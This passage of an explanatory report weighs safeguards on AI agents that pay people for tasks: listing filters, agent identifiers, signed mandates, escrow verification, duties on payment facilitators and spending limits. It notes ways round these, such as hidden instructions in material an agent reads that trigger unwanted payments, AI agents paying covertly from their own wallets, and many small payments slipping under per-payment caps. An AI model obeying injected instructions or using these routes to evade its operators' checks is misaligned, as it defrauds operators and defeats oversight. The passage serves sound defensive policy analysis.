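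They also tested seven simple rules for screening listings, such as searching for requests to create accounts. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was harmless. This is promising for catching crude abuse, but the researchers tested the rules on listings they had already studied, and reclassified two borderline listings after the rules had flagged them. They acknowledge that a careful payer could reword a request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, adds that filters need to consider combinations of harmless-looking tasks. A rule that checks one listing at a time would miss the errands in JURIST's example.

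Another approach is to give agents identifiers. GOAT Network describes ERC-8004 as the identity standard in the emerging payment system for agents. A lasting identifier could let investigators link an agent's payments across platforms. Identifiers would work best for agents whose operators want them to be accountable, since an AI making covert payments could send money without one. An identifier also reveals little about the operator unless someone has checked who registered it.

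AP2 instead records a person's authority for a payment in a signed mandate. If an agent misused that authority, investigators could at least use the mandate to identify who had granted it. Valentin, in *The Agent Economy*, objects that a mandate "can be perfectly signed and yet match no real intent". For example, an attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads and lead it to make a payment its operator never wanted, so the signature would point investigators to a victim.

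Another proposal, IETF's *VCAP* (2026), is a draft internet standard that would release the payer's money from escrow only after an independent verifier confirmed that the work had been delivered. This could give investigators a reliable link between a payment and a task. But a verifier who confirms that a worker took a photograph doesn't learn why the payer wanted it. The evidence can also expose the worker. In YeckehZaare's survey, 31 per cent of tasks already asked workers to identify themselves, and requiring more proof would give identifying information to payers who might be anonymous.

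Regulators could also put duties on intermediaries, such as payment facilitators and escrow marketplaces. Facilitators are an obvious choice because *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found x402 payments largely by looking for facilitators' addresses. Requiring them to know their customers would cover much of the current traffic, though an AI with its own wallet could send stablecoins directly.

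Such duties can exclude honest people. When JURIST's contributor signed up to RentAHuman from Iran, the platform told him that paid tasks weren't available in his country, without citing a particular law. He argues that automated compliance checks often block more than sanctions require, and that the people they exclude are often those with the fewest other ways to earn foreign income.

Even without new laws, operators can limit how much an agent may spend, and API Evangelist lists wallet spending controls among RentAHuman's features. A limit on total spending would work better than a limit on each payment, which 40 payments of $25 could all pass. Operators could also require a person to approve any payment to a new recipient, but someone who sees hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing supervisors with planted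 errors to see whether they still notice them when tired or overseeing many agents at once.
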